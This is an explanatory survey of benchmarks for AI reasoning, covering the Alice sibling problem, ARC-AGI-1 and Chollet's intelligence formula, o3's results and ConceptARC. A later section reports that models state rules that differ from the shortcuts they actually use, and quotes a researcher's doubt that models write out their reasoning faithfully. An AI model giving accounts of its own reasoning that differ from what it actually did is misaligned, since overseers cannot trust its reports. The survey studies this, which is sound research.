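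"Alice in Wonderland" tested whether models could work out how many sisters Alice's brother has from the number of brothers and sisters Alice has. Each model answered four versions of the question, which differed only in the numbers, at least 30 times each. Most models were right less than 20% of the time. GPT-4o averaged 65% and Claude 3 Opus 43%, but accuracy varied widely between versions. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. Models usually went wrong by not counting Alice herself. Because they kept repeating this mistake, taking the most common of many answers would not have helped.

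To test whether the models were failing at addition or at understanding family terms, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the description of Alice's family and changed the question. They asked how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, or how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original, the number of sisters plus one. Most models got nearly all of these right, including some that never solved the original. So they could handle the arithmetic and vocabulary but often failed to work out the family relations from the brother's perspective.

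Extra words could raise or lower scores. Adding that Alice is female raised the average score, although the word "she" had already made this clear. *PhD Knowledge Not Required* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which Mirzadeh and colleagues altered school mathematics problems. Changing names and numbers lowered models' scores, and adding one irrelevant sentence cut the score of OpenAI's o1-preview by 17.5%.

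Publishing the Alice problem may have spoiled it as a test. The paper first appeared shortly before Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and the new model solved three of the four versions every time. Nezhurina and colleagues then gave it a similar problem they had not yet published. Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters, Bob has six brothers, and the model must say how many brothers Alice has. The answer is seven, because Bob is also her brother. The model scored much lower on problems like this one, and its score again depended on the numbers used.

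They suspected that Anthropic had trained Claude on the published problem or similar ones. To see whether such training could produce this pattern, they trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original problem. Its score on most of the original versions rose from near 0% to near 100%, but it still did poorly on the related problem. This shows that their explanation is possible, but not that Claude was trained this way.

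There is also a case against reading too much into failures on simply worded questions. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better than humans* re-examines earlier language tests on which models had seemed to do worse than people. It argues that the original researchers had overestimated people and underestimated models, and that both have trouble with questions where a natural inference counts as a mistake. This objection applies more to SimpleBench, where the solver must guess how literally to take a story, than to the question about Alice's siblings, because changing four sisters and one brother to one sister and four brothers seems unlikely to call for a different reading.

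Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, were less sensitive to changed numbers but still affected by them. OpenAI's o1-preview solved nearly every version of the Alice problem and of a harder problem about cousins, on which GPT-4o scored below 20%. But on a puzzle about overlapping groups of colleagues, o1-preview scored under 60% with one number and over 80% with another. Chance could explain part of that difference, which is much smaller than GPT-4's. The scores of two other reasoning models, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also varied strongly with the numbers.

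The models in these experiments all date from early 2025 or earlier. SimpleBench scores suggest that misleading details cause errors much less often in 2026 models. But each SimpleBench question has fixed wording, so a high score doesn't show whether a model would still answer correctly with different numbers.

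## ARC-AGI-1: grid puzzles built on a definition of intelligence

GAIA and SimpleBench score a system by how many questions it answers correctly, regardless of how much its developers prepared it. ARC-AGI-1 is based on Chollet's argument that a test of intelligence has to account for that preparation, because developers can "buy" skill at a known task with built-in knowledge or training data.

Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on built-in knowledge. Engineers wrote the rules it used to judge positions, and it searched through huge numbers of moves. The engineers learned how to build a chess program but little about how people think, and the program was useful only for similar board games. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, got its skill from practice. It trained for the equivalent of 45,000 years on a version with 16 of the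 game's more than 100 characters, and it beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions took only days to find strategies that beat it reliably.

Chollet's most extreme example is a lookup table that developers fill with game situations and a good move for each. In a new situation, the program plays the move stored under the most similar one. Since developers can generate as many situations as they like, such a table could eventually play any video game well, but adding entries for one game would never help it play a different one.

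### Chollet's definition and formula

Chollet defines intelligence as **skill-acquisition efficiency**, meaning how much skill a system gains at new tasks relative to the prior knowledge and experience it uses. He distinguishes the learning system from the program it produces. When developers train a network to play a game, his definition of intelligence applies to the training procedure, and the trained network has only some level of skill at the game.

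To make this precise, Chollet measures knowledge using **algorithmic complexity**, written H, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because the program has to contain nearly all of them. H(A | B) is the length of the shortest program that produces A when it can also use B, so it is small if B already contains most of A. The solution to a task is a program, so H can also measure how much of the solution a system already has.

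For tasks with a required level of skill, Chollet defines the intelligence of a system IS as:

$$I_{IS}=\underset{T\in scope}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\cdot\theta_T\sum_{C}P_C\cdot\frac{GD_{IS,T,C}}{P_{IS,T}+E_{IS,T,C}}\right]$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $scope$ | The set of tasks T over which the formula averages |
| $\theta_T$ | The level of skill that counts as solving task T |
| $\omega_T$ | The value that the evaluator places on solving T |
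| $C$, $P_C$ | A course of training that brings the system to the required level, and the probability of that course |
| $P_{IS,T}$ | **Priors**: the share of the shortest solution that the system contains before training |
| $E_{IS,T,C}$ | **Experience**: the relevant information in the training that was new to the system, as a multiple of the length of the solution |
| $GD_{IS,T,C}$ | **Generalization difficulty**: the share of the solution still missing from the untrained system and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training, taken together |

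Let S be the shortest solution, R the simplest program that performs perfectly in training, IS₀ the untrained system, ISₜ the system at training step t and Dₜ the data it receives at that step. The three quantities in the fraction are then:

$$P=\frac{H(S)-H(S\mid IS_0)}{H(S)}\qquad E=\frac{1}{H(S)}\sum_t\left[H(S\mid IS_t)-H(S\mid IS_t,D_t)\right]\qquad GD=\frac{H(S\mid R,IS_0)}{H(S)}$$

Generalization difficulty is the least familiar of them, and Chollet illustrates it with points on a line. In training, a program learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if greater than zero", but it fails on the test point, −0.1, which is "true". A program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearest one would have been right, although it is longer. If the simplest rule from training always worked in the test, the task would have a generalization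 difficulty of zero, and solving it would not count toward a system's intelligence.

Suppose two programs learn a new game to the same level, A in 10 rounds and B in 100. All the numbers here are invented. Let $\omega_T\cdot\theta_T$ be 1, and let both programs always succeed. Both start with a fifth of the solution, so their priors are 0.2, and the generalization difficulty is 0.4. A absorbs information the first time it appears, and its experience comes to 0.6. B's experience comes to 1.8, because information it fails to absorb counts again when it reappears. A's result is 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.5, and B's is 0.4 / (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.2. On this task, A therefore counts as two and a half times as intelligent as B, even though they play equally well.

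Suppose a program C plays just as well because an engineer wrote the whole solution into it. C already contains everything it needs, so its generalization difficulty and its intelligence score are both zero. Chollet would credit the intelligence to the engineer.

The result also depends on which tasks the evaluator values. People are very good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but they are worse at finding the longest route than a simple rule of always going to the farthest point. Chollet concludes that human intelligence is specialised, and that it makes no sense to measure machines on a universal scale. He therefore limits the scope to tasks that matter to people.

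Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but says it is hard to deny that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. That weaker claim is enough to justify measuring skill-acquisition efficiency.

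### What the score leaves out

Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that produces given data. The ARC-AGI-1 score is the percentage of tasks that a system solves. It includes no estimate of the system's priors, its experience, or how hard it is to generalize to each task.

Chollet tried to control these quantities through the design instead. He listed the core knowledge that the tasks assume, provided only a few examples of each rule and made every task different. He acknowledged that he hadn't measured generalization difficulty or shown that success on the puzzles predicts success at anything else. The controls also depend on how developers train their systems. Training on a hundred thousand similar puzzles gives a system more experience, but each solved task still counts the same toward its score.

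The formula measures information and does not account for computing power. Two systems that learn equally well from the same data get the same result even if one uses a thousand times as much electricity. Chollet mentions computation, time, energy and risk as factors that others might want to add. Computing power later became one of the main points of dispute about the benchmark.

### The puzzles and the people who tried them

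Chollet made the 1,000 tasks himself, mostly by hand. He didn't want to generate them with a program, because a developer who worked out how it worked could solve every task it produced. He published 400 training tasks and 400 harder evaluation tasks and kept 200 hidden. The organisers later split the hidden tasks into semi-private and private sets of 100 each.

A task has 3.3 worked examples on average and usually one test grid. Grids range from 1 × 1 to 30 × 30 cells, in up to ten colours. The solver has to choose the size of the "after" grid and colour every cell correctly. Guessing is hopeless, because a grid of 9 × 10 cells, about the typical size, can be coloured in 10⁹⁰ ways. Chollet allowed three tries, and the current rules allow two.

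Chollet had little evidence that people could do the tasks. Three people with high IQs tried them independently, and at least one of them solved each task. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) collected much better data for *H-ARC*, recruiting 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They gave most participants five randomly chosen tasks each, so about ten people tried every public task.

| Result | Training tasks | Public evaluation tasks |
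|---|---|---|
| Average success with one try | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Average success with two tries | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Average success with three tries | 76.2% | 64.2% |
| Tasks that at least one person solved in three tries | 98.8% | 98.8% |

About a third of the participants solved every evaluation task they attempted, and about a sixth solved none. A quarter of those who started on the evaluation tasks left before the end. The average of 64.2% would fall to 55.9% if they had failed every task they skipped, and rise to 68.9% if they had solved them all. Participants received $10 whatever their results, plus a possible $1 bonus, so people with more reason to persist might do better.

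*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study for a human score of 77% on the public evaluation tasks, and says elsewhere that people solve ARC tasks with near-perfect accuracy. The study reported an average of 64.2%, which supports neither claim.

### Searching for a program

Chollet suggested treating each puzzle as a programming problem, in which the worked examples specify what the program must do. The simplest way to find such a program is to try a great many:

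1. Write a library of small operations, such as "find the red shape", "move a shape up one cell" and "rotate the grid".
2. Combine the operations into candidate programs, starting with the shortest.
3. Run each candidate on the "before" grids and discard it unless it produces every "after" grid exactly.
4. Run the survivors on the test grid and submit the most promising answers.

The number of candidate programs grows very fast with their length. A library of 100 operations gives 10,000 programs of two steps, 100 million of four and a trillion of six. This method therefore works only when the rule is short or when the programmer has included an operation that performs much of the transformation.

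The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching in this way. The entries solved different tasks, and together they solved about half. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) likewise puts the share solvable by "basic brute enumeration" at up to 50%. The combined score relies on hindsight, because a competitor wouldn't know which entry to trust on each task. Still, it means about half of the private tasks did not require the flexible intelligence Chollet wanted to measure. He had expected competitions to expose such shortcuts if they existed.

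Progress was slow for the next few years. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who helped create ConceptARC, writes in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* that the best competition score was still only around 35% in early 2024. That June, Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, with a grand prize for an open-source program that could solve 85% of the private tasks.

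### Letting a language model write the programs

A person looking at a puzzle ignores most possible rules because they are obviously irrelevant. Language models made a similar search possible by proposing plausible programs first. GPT-4o scored about 5% when it had to produce the answer directly. In 2024 the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt instead used the model to write about 8,000 programs for each task.

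In the system LeGris and colleagues describe, the prompt presented each puzzle as both text and images, along with worked examples of the reasoning. GPT-4o then wrote code to turn the "before" grids into the "after" grids and tried to correct its mistakes. A vote among the programs decided which answers to submit. The system solved 42% of the public evaluation tasks with two tries. Most of the improvement over 5% must have come from sampling and checking, since the underlying model was the same.

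The system solved 168 of the 400 tasks, and people solved all but two of those. People alone solved another 225, and neither solved the remaining seven. The comparison favours people, because a task counted as solved by people if any one of about ten participants got it right.

### Training on the puzzle itself

A language model's **weights**, the numbers that determine its output, normally stay fixed after training. In **test-time training**, a program adjusts them again for each puzzle before the model tries to solve it. If the puzzle has three worked examples, the program hides one of the "after" grids, trains the model to predict it from the other two examples, and repeats this with each of the others.

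Three examples aren't enough to train on, so the program makes variations by rotating and mirroring the grids or swapping their colours. A square grid has eight orientations, and there are about 3.6 million ways to rearrange ten colours, so one example can yield millions of variations. Many systems also solve several variations of the test grid, reverse the changes and compare the answers.

Test-time training produced the best results of the 2024 competition. The ARChitects team scored 53.5% on the private tasks with open-source code, and MindsAI, which did not publish its code, scored 55.5%. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues at MIT used the method on a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and solved 53% of the public evaluation tasks. According to ARC Prize, this was a sixfold improvement over fine-tuned models that did not use test-time training.

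In another 2024 paper, Wen-Ding Li, Kevin Ellis and colleagues trained two versions of the same kind of network. One wrote a program for the rule, which they called induction, and the other drew the "after" grid directly, which they called transduction. Even with the same training data, the two versions were good at different kinds of task, which explains why entrants often combined methods.

Chollet had wanted tasks that could not easily be used to generate new data, but developers got around this by rotating and recolouring the grids. In terms of his formula, they were supplying the prior knowledge that a rule usually still holds when a grid is turned or its colours change. Supplying it seems fair because people presumably know this too, though they don't need thousands of exercises to use it.

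Mitchell was surprised by how well the methods worked, and a little disappointed. She had liked ARC because a solver was supposed to need hardly any training on puzzles of this type and only a few examples of each rule. The winning entries relied on far more training and far more examples.

### OpenAI's o3

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model. ARC Prize had tested a preview version with two amounts of computing power:

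| Setting | Attempts per task | Semi-private tasks | Public evaluation tasks | Cost per semi-private task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 6 | 75.7% | 82.8% | $26 |
| Higher | 1,024 | 87.5% | 91.5% | $4,560 |

ARC Prize estimated these costs and has revised them as OpenAI's prices changed. Its original estimate for the lower setting was about $20 per task, compared with about $5 for a person.

As Mitchell understands it, the system ran the same prompt separately for each attempt and then returned the most common answer. The published totals average about 56,000 tokens, or pieces of words, per attempt in both settings, so the higher setting used more attempts rather than longer reasoning. Using 171 times as many attempts raised the semi-private score by 12 points.

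OpenAI had trained this version on 300 of the 400 public training tasks. The rules allowed this, since Chollet had published those tasks partly so that developers could familiarise their systems with core knowledge. The tasks also don't contain the answers to the hidden ones. But ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without this training, so it couldn't tell how much the training had helped.

The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 did much worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives it 41% on the semi-private tasks at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it returned too few answers for a reliable score. Any of several differences from the earlier version could have lowered the score. OpenAI said that it hadn't trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI, and that this was a different model, with less computing power available and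 further training for chat and other products.

The setback was temporary, and ARC-AGI-1 became saturated. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think had passed 96% at $7.17 per task, according to Vahdati and colleagues. Large laboratories' use of synthetic puzzles for training may account for some of the later gains.

### What Chollet concluded, and the replies

In ARC Prize's analysis of the preview, Chollet called o3 a "genuine breakthrough" in adapting to new tasks. In his view, an ordinary language model stores small programs and responds to a prompt by applying the one that fits, so it fails when a task requires a new combination of them. He guessed that o3 overcame this by searching through many possible chains of written reasoning, using another model to evaluate which were promising. Each chain would serve as a new program written in ordinary language.

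Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought Chollet's guess about how o3 worked was misguided. In his view, o1 and o3 could each be a single language model writing out its reasoning from beginning to end, with no separate search. OpenAI hadn't disclosed enough to determine who was right. The scores are good evidence that o3 could solve unfamiliar grid puzzles, but they don't show how it did so, and Chollet's claim about new abilities doesn't depend on his guess.

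He also argued that more computing power could not have produced these results from GPT-4. That may be true, but his comparison with GPT-4o's 5% makes the jump look larger than it was. Greenblatt had already reached 42% on the public tasks with GPT-4o, against 82.8% for o3 at the lower setting. ARC Prize also reports that a large ensemble of inexpensive competition entries could score 81% on the private set. o3 was the first single model to do so well with a very simple prompt.

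Mitchell objected to the amount of computation, writing on social media that solving the tasks by "brute-force compute" defeated their purpose. She later withdrew the phrase, because a language model writes out selected lines of reasoning instead of trying them all. Her objection applies mainly to the higher setting, since the lower one reached 75.7% with six attempts. Chollet's formula doesn't count computation, but he also thought cost mattered, and ARC Prize now requires developers to report it.

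Mitchell was more interested in whether o3 had learned concepts that it could use elsewhere. She cited, as a warning, a network that had learned to play the video game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. When researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, the network played dramatically worse. It had apparently learned which action to take for each pattern of pixels, without any concept of a paddle. The ARC-AGI-1 score can't rule out something similar in o3, because most tasks have only one test grid. Mitchell proposed testing systems on variations of each task and on the same concepts outside the grids.

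Chollet agreed that o3 was not artificial general intelligence. Even at the higher setting, it failed about 9% of the public tasks, including some that are easy for people. At the lower setting, it solved 82.8% of the public tasks, well above the 60.2% that LeGris and colleagues' participants averaged with two tries, but below the 97.8% that at least one participant solved. Chollet says that general intelligence will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

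### Small networks trained only on puzzles

Chollet's definition is hard to apply to a model like o3 because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much relevant material was in its training data. Some researchers have trained small networks from scratch on ARC puzzles, which makes the networks' priors and experience easier to trace.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao, goes furthest in this direction. It has only 76,000 parameters and trains from scratch on each puzzle by searching for a compact description of it. ARC Prize reports that it solved 20% of the evaluation tasks, at roughly 20 minutes per puzzle. This score is modest, but the network trained on no puzzle other than the one it was solving.

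The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published in 2025, reached 45% with 7 million parameters. It starts with a draft answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. It updates the notes several times using the puzzle and the draft, then uses the notes to improve the draft. It can repeat this cycle up to 16 times. The Decoder points out that the model benefits greatly from modified copies of the training puzzles.

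Repeated correction may not have produced the Tiny Recursive Model's high score. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes an ordinary small network that does about as well without repeated correction. The network's developer also objects to the Tiny Recursive Model's stated size of 7 million parameters, which leaves out more than 100 million others that the model learns as labels for individual puzzles and their variations. He argues that with so many labels, the model begins to resemble a lookup table.

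His own network shows how much these systems gain from training on many puzzles together. It trains on the worked examples of all the test puzzles at once, with a learned label for each puzzle. Its score fell from 44% to 20% when he trained it on each puzzle separately, and to 24% when he removed the labels. Some critics called the method "training on the test". He replies that the network is never given the answers to the test grids, and that every solver is allowed to study the worked examples. That is a good defence against the charge of cheating, but the network's situation still differs from that of a person who meets a puzzle for the first time without having studied 399 others from the same test.

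The best result so far for a network of this kind comes from the technology company Cognizant. Its *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network of 75 million parameters that solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks with two tries at each. Training it and producing the answers took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. The network works much like a language model, filling in the answer cell by cell, but its vocabulary consists of ten colours and four markers, such as one for the end of a row.

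Several design choices suit the network to the puzzles. It receives each cell's row and column, so it doesn't have to infer the grid's shape from a long string of colours. During training, it predicts four cells or markers ahead instead of one, which raised the score from about 70% to 76%. It also trains on recoloured, rotated, reflected and enlarged puzzles. To choose an answer, the system solves several versions of the same puzzle and discards candidates that break a pattern found in all the examples, such as a fixed ratio between the sizes of the before and after grids. It then ranks the rest by the probability the network assigns them across the versions.

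The 76% is Cognizant's own figure, and it comes from public tasks that the developers could study while they improved the design. The Decoder notes that many language models do much worse on semi-private tasks than on public ones. A network trained from scratch can't have picked up answers from the web, but its developers may still have tuned its design to the public tasks.

Even with that allowance, the result counts against Chollet's 2019 suggestion that a human-level ARC solver would be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called the idea "highly speculative" and warned that it would fail if the puzzles were vulnerable to unintelligent shortcuts. Cognizant's network can only colour in grids, yet it scores above the average for LeGris and colleagues' participants on the public tasks.

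The result also supports the objection in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that a test built so closely around one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for that class rather than general intelligence. This objection is stronger against the benchmark than against Chollet's definition, because his formula would count the built-in grid structure and the training puzzles against the network, and would average its results over every task in the scope, including those it cannot attempt.

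## ConceptARC: whether a correct answer shows the right concept

Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks have a single test grid, so a solver can answer correctly with a rule that happens to work only on that grid. ConceptARC tests each concept repeatedly. Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell chose 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "same and different" and "count", and made ten tasks by hand for each (*The ConceptARC Benchmark*). Every task has three test grids, which makes 30 per concept and 480 in all.

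The puzzles about sameness show how much the variations differ. In one, the solver keeps only the objects that have the same shape, and in another, only the lines that run in the same direction. In a third, a grey line divides the grid in two, and the solver copies both parts if they are identical and only the left part if they aren't. A trick may solve a single puzzle, and the designers admit that in a few the right answer is just a copy of the test grid. They argue that no trick is likely to solve most of the grids for a concept, so a high score across all 30 is strong evidence that the solver has grasped the concept.

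They also made the puzzles easier than those in ARC-AGI-1, which they thought might be too hard to reveal real progress. These were the scores in 2023, with three guesses per grid:

| Solver | Average over the 16 concepts | Worst concept | Best concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91% | 83% | 97% |
| Winning program from the 2020 ARC competition | 51% | 23% | 77% |
| Runner-up in that competition | 28% | 3% | 57% |
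| GPT-4 | 19% | 3% | 33% |

The human scores come from 415 people recruited online. Many of their mistakes were near misses. For example, one person correctly copied an object into a blue rectangle but also deleted the original. The winning program's answer to the same puzzle showed no sign of copying.

### Asking for the rule as well as the grid

By 2025 the best models scored about as well as people. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, investigated whether they were using the concepts that the puzzles were meant to test. The team, which included Mitchell and Moskvichev, gave all 480 test grids to three reasoning models and asked for two things each time: the finished grid and the rule in words. In the text condition, the models received each grid as rows of digits, with one digit per colour. In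 the image condition, they saw a picture, as people do. The researchers ran both conditions with and without the option of writing and running Python code. Each model had one attempt per grid:

| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Image | Image, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
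| People | – | – | 73.0% | – |

The human figure comes from the 2023 participants and is lower than 91% because it counts only their first guesses. Claude's score would have been 72.5% instead of 60.2% if the researchers had accepted correct grids in other formats.

The researchers then sorted the rules into those that expressed the intended concept, those that fitted the worked examples in an unintended way, and those that didn't fit the examples at all.

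One of Claude's rules shows how an unintended rule can work. The puzzle shows a single row of coloured cells, and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the digits that appear least often and, if there are several, to take the second smallest. It gave the right answer. The rows below are invented, but they show how this can happen:

| Row | Colour in the middle | Claude's rule |
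|---|---|---|
| First example: 2 2 2 5 2 2 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Second example: 1 4 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Test: 2 6 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Variation: 6 2 8 | 2 | 6 |

In the first example, 5 is the rarest digit. In the second example and the test row, all three digits appear equally often, and the second smallest happens to be in the middle. Swapping the test row's first two cells puts 2 in the middle, but Claude's rule still gives 6 because it ignores position. A person looking at coloured squares couldn't have used this rule, since the digits appear only in the text version.

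Extra test grids don't catch every such rule. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape by choosing the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule often works because the shapes on top hide parts of the bottom one. According to Beger and colleagues, the rule would have worked on all the test grids for that puzzle, but it would fail if the bottom shape were mostly uncovered and a shape above it were thin and sprawling.

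The next table shows which rules accompanied the correct grids. The model figures are for text with Python.

| Solver | Intended | Unintended, but fits the examples | Doesn't fit the examples | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

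Just over a quarter of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. The human figure is uncertain because many of people's explanations were unclear. Excluding those raises it to 9%. If every unclear explanation reflected an unintended or wrong rule, it would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be much smaller than 7% against 27%. The 2023 study had also excluded 55 people for giving empty or nonsensical explanations, so the remaining participants were probably better than average at explaining themselves.

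A stricter score would count only correct grids with an intended rule. By that measure, o3 gets 55% of all grids and people get between 54% and 68%, depending on what their unclear explanations meant.

### Whether the stated rule is the one the model used

A model could solve a puzzle one way and describe a different method. According to NYU Tandon's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Pavel Izmailov, who works with Anthropic's reasoning team, told Quanta that he doubts current training methods encourage models to write out their reasoning faithfully. He was referring to the long chain of steps before an answer. The ConceptARC rules were part of the answer itself, but the same problem could affect them too.

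Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid matched the rule that came with it. In the text condition, 98% of o3's grids matched, as did 94% of Gemini's and 92% of Claude's. The check reveals little when the grid is correct, because the intended rule and the shortcut both produce that grid. In the test row above, the answer 6 fits both "take the middle colour" and Claude's rule.

Wrong grids are more revealing. The published percentages for o3, again for text with Python, correspond to these counts:

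| Rule that o3 stated | Correct grids | Wrong grids |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 264 | 11 |
| Unintended, but fits the examples | 76 | 61 |
| Doesn't fit the examples | 23 | 42 |
| Unclear or missing | 0 | 3 |

o3 coloured the grid correctly 96% of the time when it stated an intended rule, but only 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the examples. Since nearly all its grids matched its stated rules, most of the 61 wrong grids must be what the unintended rule produces where it differs from the intended one. This is good evidence that o3 was using many of these unintended rules, rather than describing a sound method badly. It also means that errors on the test grids revealed almost half of them.

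Sorting the rules took judgement. When four people independently classified 192 of them, any two agreed about 85% of the time. One debatable case is Gemini's rule for a puzzle about "inside and outside". The rule turned a magenta cell black if the cell touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. The researchers treated this as a substitute for the concept, although it comes close to defining "outside". It isn't quite equivalent, because it would leave the centre cell of a solid 3 × 3 block outside the shape unchanged.

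People also use shortcuts, and they can't always say how they solved something. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* describes an earlier study by Acquaviva and colleagues in which people wrote instructions for ARC puzzles, and other people tried to follow them without seeing the worked examples. The instructions were good enough about 88% of the time. So people can usually put a rule into words, but failing to do so is weak evidence that someone lacks the concept. A vague explanation from a model is also weak evidence. The evidence is stronger when the model's explanation gives a precise rule about the order of digits and its grid follows that rule.

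A fairer comparison would also give people the digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might then find some of the same numerical shortcuts, and that nobody has tested this. They reply that they are disputing the inference from a high score to humanlike abstraction, which others have drawn from scores on this same text format. Their reply is a sound argument against that inference, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between people and models comes from the format.

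### Wrong answers from misreading the grid

A low score can understate how often a model finds the intended rule. In the image condition with Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the grids but coloured only 29.2% correctly. For Gemini the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%, and for Claude 14.4% and 6.9%. The models often got the size of the grid wrong, put an object slightly out of place or confused colours. Such visual errors affected about half of o3's answers and over three-quarters of Gemini's. More reasoning didn't help o3 with images, but Python did, probably because the model could then use image-processing software.

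With text, o3 stated the intended rule for 57% of the grids, so it was worse at both finding and applying rules when given images. Misreading doesn't fully explain the low image scores, although a solver that has misread the examples may have no chance of finding the rule.

Text input also causes difficulties because the digits arrive row by row. In a grid 30 cells wide, a cell and the one directly below it are 30 digits apart, so a vertical line that is obvious in a picture is scattered through the text. *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* reports that GPT-4 solved only 13 of 50 very simple ARC tasks as text, and links its failures to trouble identifying objects in a sequence. Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025) suspect that text loses information by flattening the grid, and that images can lose it by blurring the boundaries between cells.

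If reading the grids is the problem, larger grids should be harder for models even when the rule is no more complicated. A few days after OpenAI announced o3, anokas published *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, which sorted the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks by the total number of cells in their worked examples. Models before o3 did well on the smallest tasks but struggled above about 512 cells, while o3 coped with up to perhaps 4,096. People's success hardly depended on size. Most tasks have around 1,000 cells, so a model that learns to handle grids of that size can suddenly solve many more puzzles without getting better at finding rules. This may explain part of o3's jump on ARC-AGI-1.

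Larger puzzles might still be harder in ways that human scores don't reveal, so anokas also enlarged puzzles while keeping their rules. Doubling every row and column gives a grid with four times as many cells that looks much the same to a person. Of 39 tasks that o1-mini had solved at the first try, it solved only eight when they were enlarged. Chance explains some of the drop, since the 39 came from 57 tasks that o1-mini had solved in an earlier test, and it had already failed to repeat about a third of those successes. But it failed about four-fifths of the 39 when the grids were enlarged. The experiment doesn't show whether the model had trouble reading the larger grids or writing them, since it also had more cells to fill in correctly.

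Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to separate perception from rule-finding. They used three sets of visual puzzles, including one with grids of 5 × 5 cells. First a model described each picture in words without seeing the others, so the description couldn't reveal how "before" turned into "after". Then a model received the pictures and the descriptions and tried to solve the puzzle. This worked significantly better than giving the same model the pictures alone. When a strong model wrote the descriptions and a weak one solved the puzzles, the pair scored close to the strong model alone.

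The researchers also read the models' reasoning and attributed about 80% of the failures to perception. They classified each failure by the first step that went wrong, so misreading a grid counts as a perception failure even if the model would also have missed the rule. The 80% could therefore overstate how many of the failed puzzles the models would solve with better perception.

The limits of perception are also hard to define. Wang and colleagues told the describing model to pay attention to features that people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes. But seeing a patch of cells as one object is part of the core knowledge that ARC puzzles assume. A model might miscount the columns of a grid, or it might read every cell correctly but see no objects. The designers meant to test for the second failure but not the first, so putting both under "perception" makes the benchmark look less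 valid than it is.

Wang and colleagues make a stronger point about the format. People find the puzzles far harder as lists of numbers, but nobody would conclude that they had lost their fluid intelligence. Anokas asks whether the fault lies with the benchmark or the models, since a generally intelligent system should perhaps be able to handle an awkward format.

The explanations can be hard to tell apart, as an experiment with symbols shows. Beger and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks with the ten digits replaced by symbols such as "!" and "&". Its score fell from 77% to 63% in one pair of runs and from 81% to 67% in another. They suggest that the model had become too used to the digits through training on ARC tasks, which would make the usual score too high, but they call the result preliminary. Strings of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to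 read, in which case the new score is too low.

### Ten test grids for every rule

A single grid is weak evidence of whether a solver has grasped a concept, because the solver can get it right through a shortcut or wrong through a slip. ConceptARC's designers had doubted that a program could generate interesting variations on a concept. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a program that combines a scene, a way of selecting objects and an action, such as "recolour whatever is inside the rectangle". They used it to make 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each of the 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three worked examples and ten test grids. They checked every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. A person asked to guess each puzzle's concept was right 97% of the time.

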